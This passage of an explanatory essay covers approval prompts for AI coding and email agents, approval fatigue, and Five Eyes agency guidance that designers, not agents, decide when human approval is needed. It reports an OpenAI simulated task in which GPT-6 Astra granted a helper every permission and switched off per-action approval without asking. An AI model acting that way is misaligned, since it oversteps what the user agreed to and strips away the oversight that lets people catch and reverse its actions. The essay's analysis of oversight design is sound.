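Wang and colleagues accept that the current approval process is "broken". They say a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts and turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose, among other remedies, that a model read the task before work begins and ask first about any ambiguous parts. It could also draft rules for the user to edit. Both would put the questions at the planning stage, where Claude Code's users already reject far more of what they see.

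Some individual steps still deserve a person's attention. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, despite the 13.6 per cent figure. The advice is consistent with the study, because someone who gets one question a week about her own database is in a very different position from a paid tester on his fiftieth prompt. No one has tested whether she would do much better.

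### Who decides which steps need approval

Someone must also decide which steps go to which judge. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise that system designers or operators should decide when an agent needs human approval, and should not delegate this decision to the agent.

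An agent that can change its own approval requirements, or its helper's, can remove the protection against all later actions in one step. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would monitor a software project, fix failing tests and merge the results. According to OpenAI, Astra gave the helper every available permission in three connected services and turned off approval for individual actions, without asking. It then scheduled the helper to run. The user had asked for some automatic changes, but she had not agreed to waive approval for everything the helper did.

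The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions in advance. They suggest checkpoints wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. They say an organisation should classify other actions by their likely impact, the probability of harm and how easily someone could reverse them. These criteria correspond roughly to *L* and *p* in the rule for asking, but none corresponds to *q*, the chance that the person asked will notice anything wrong. An organisation could therefore apply them carefully and still send one tired employee fifty approval requests an hour.

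The advice does allow automated judges. It recommends that a second agent check new tasks against policy, that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. Auto-review and auto mode fit the moderate-stakes level. They fit the high-stakes level only if the user's original request counts as her approval, which is reasonable if she named the exact records to delete but doubtful if she wrote "clean up".

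"High impact" needs a definition, just as "acting" does. The guidance is written for governments and companies, which can pay someone to define it. The lawyer has to define the term herself or accept the defaults of whoever built her agent, and those defaults are unlikely to cover unread mail.

The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This seems to conflict with their advice against letting the agent decide when it needs approval, because the agent often has the most information for recognising an uncertain case. Both recommendations can be followed if the agent can add requests for approval but never remove any. The designer or user lists the steps that always need approval, the software enforces that list, and the agent uses its own estimates only for steps outside it. The lawyer's agent could then ask before applying a label that it would normally apply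 without checking, but it could never choose to empty Trash without her approval.
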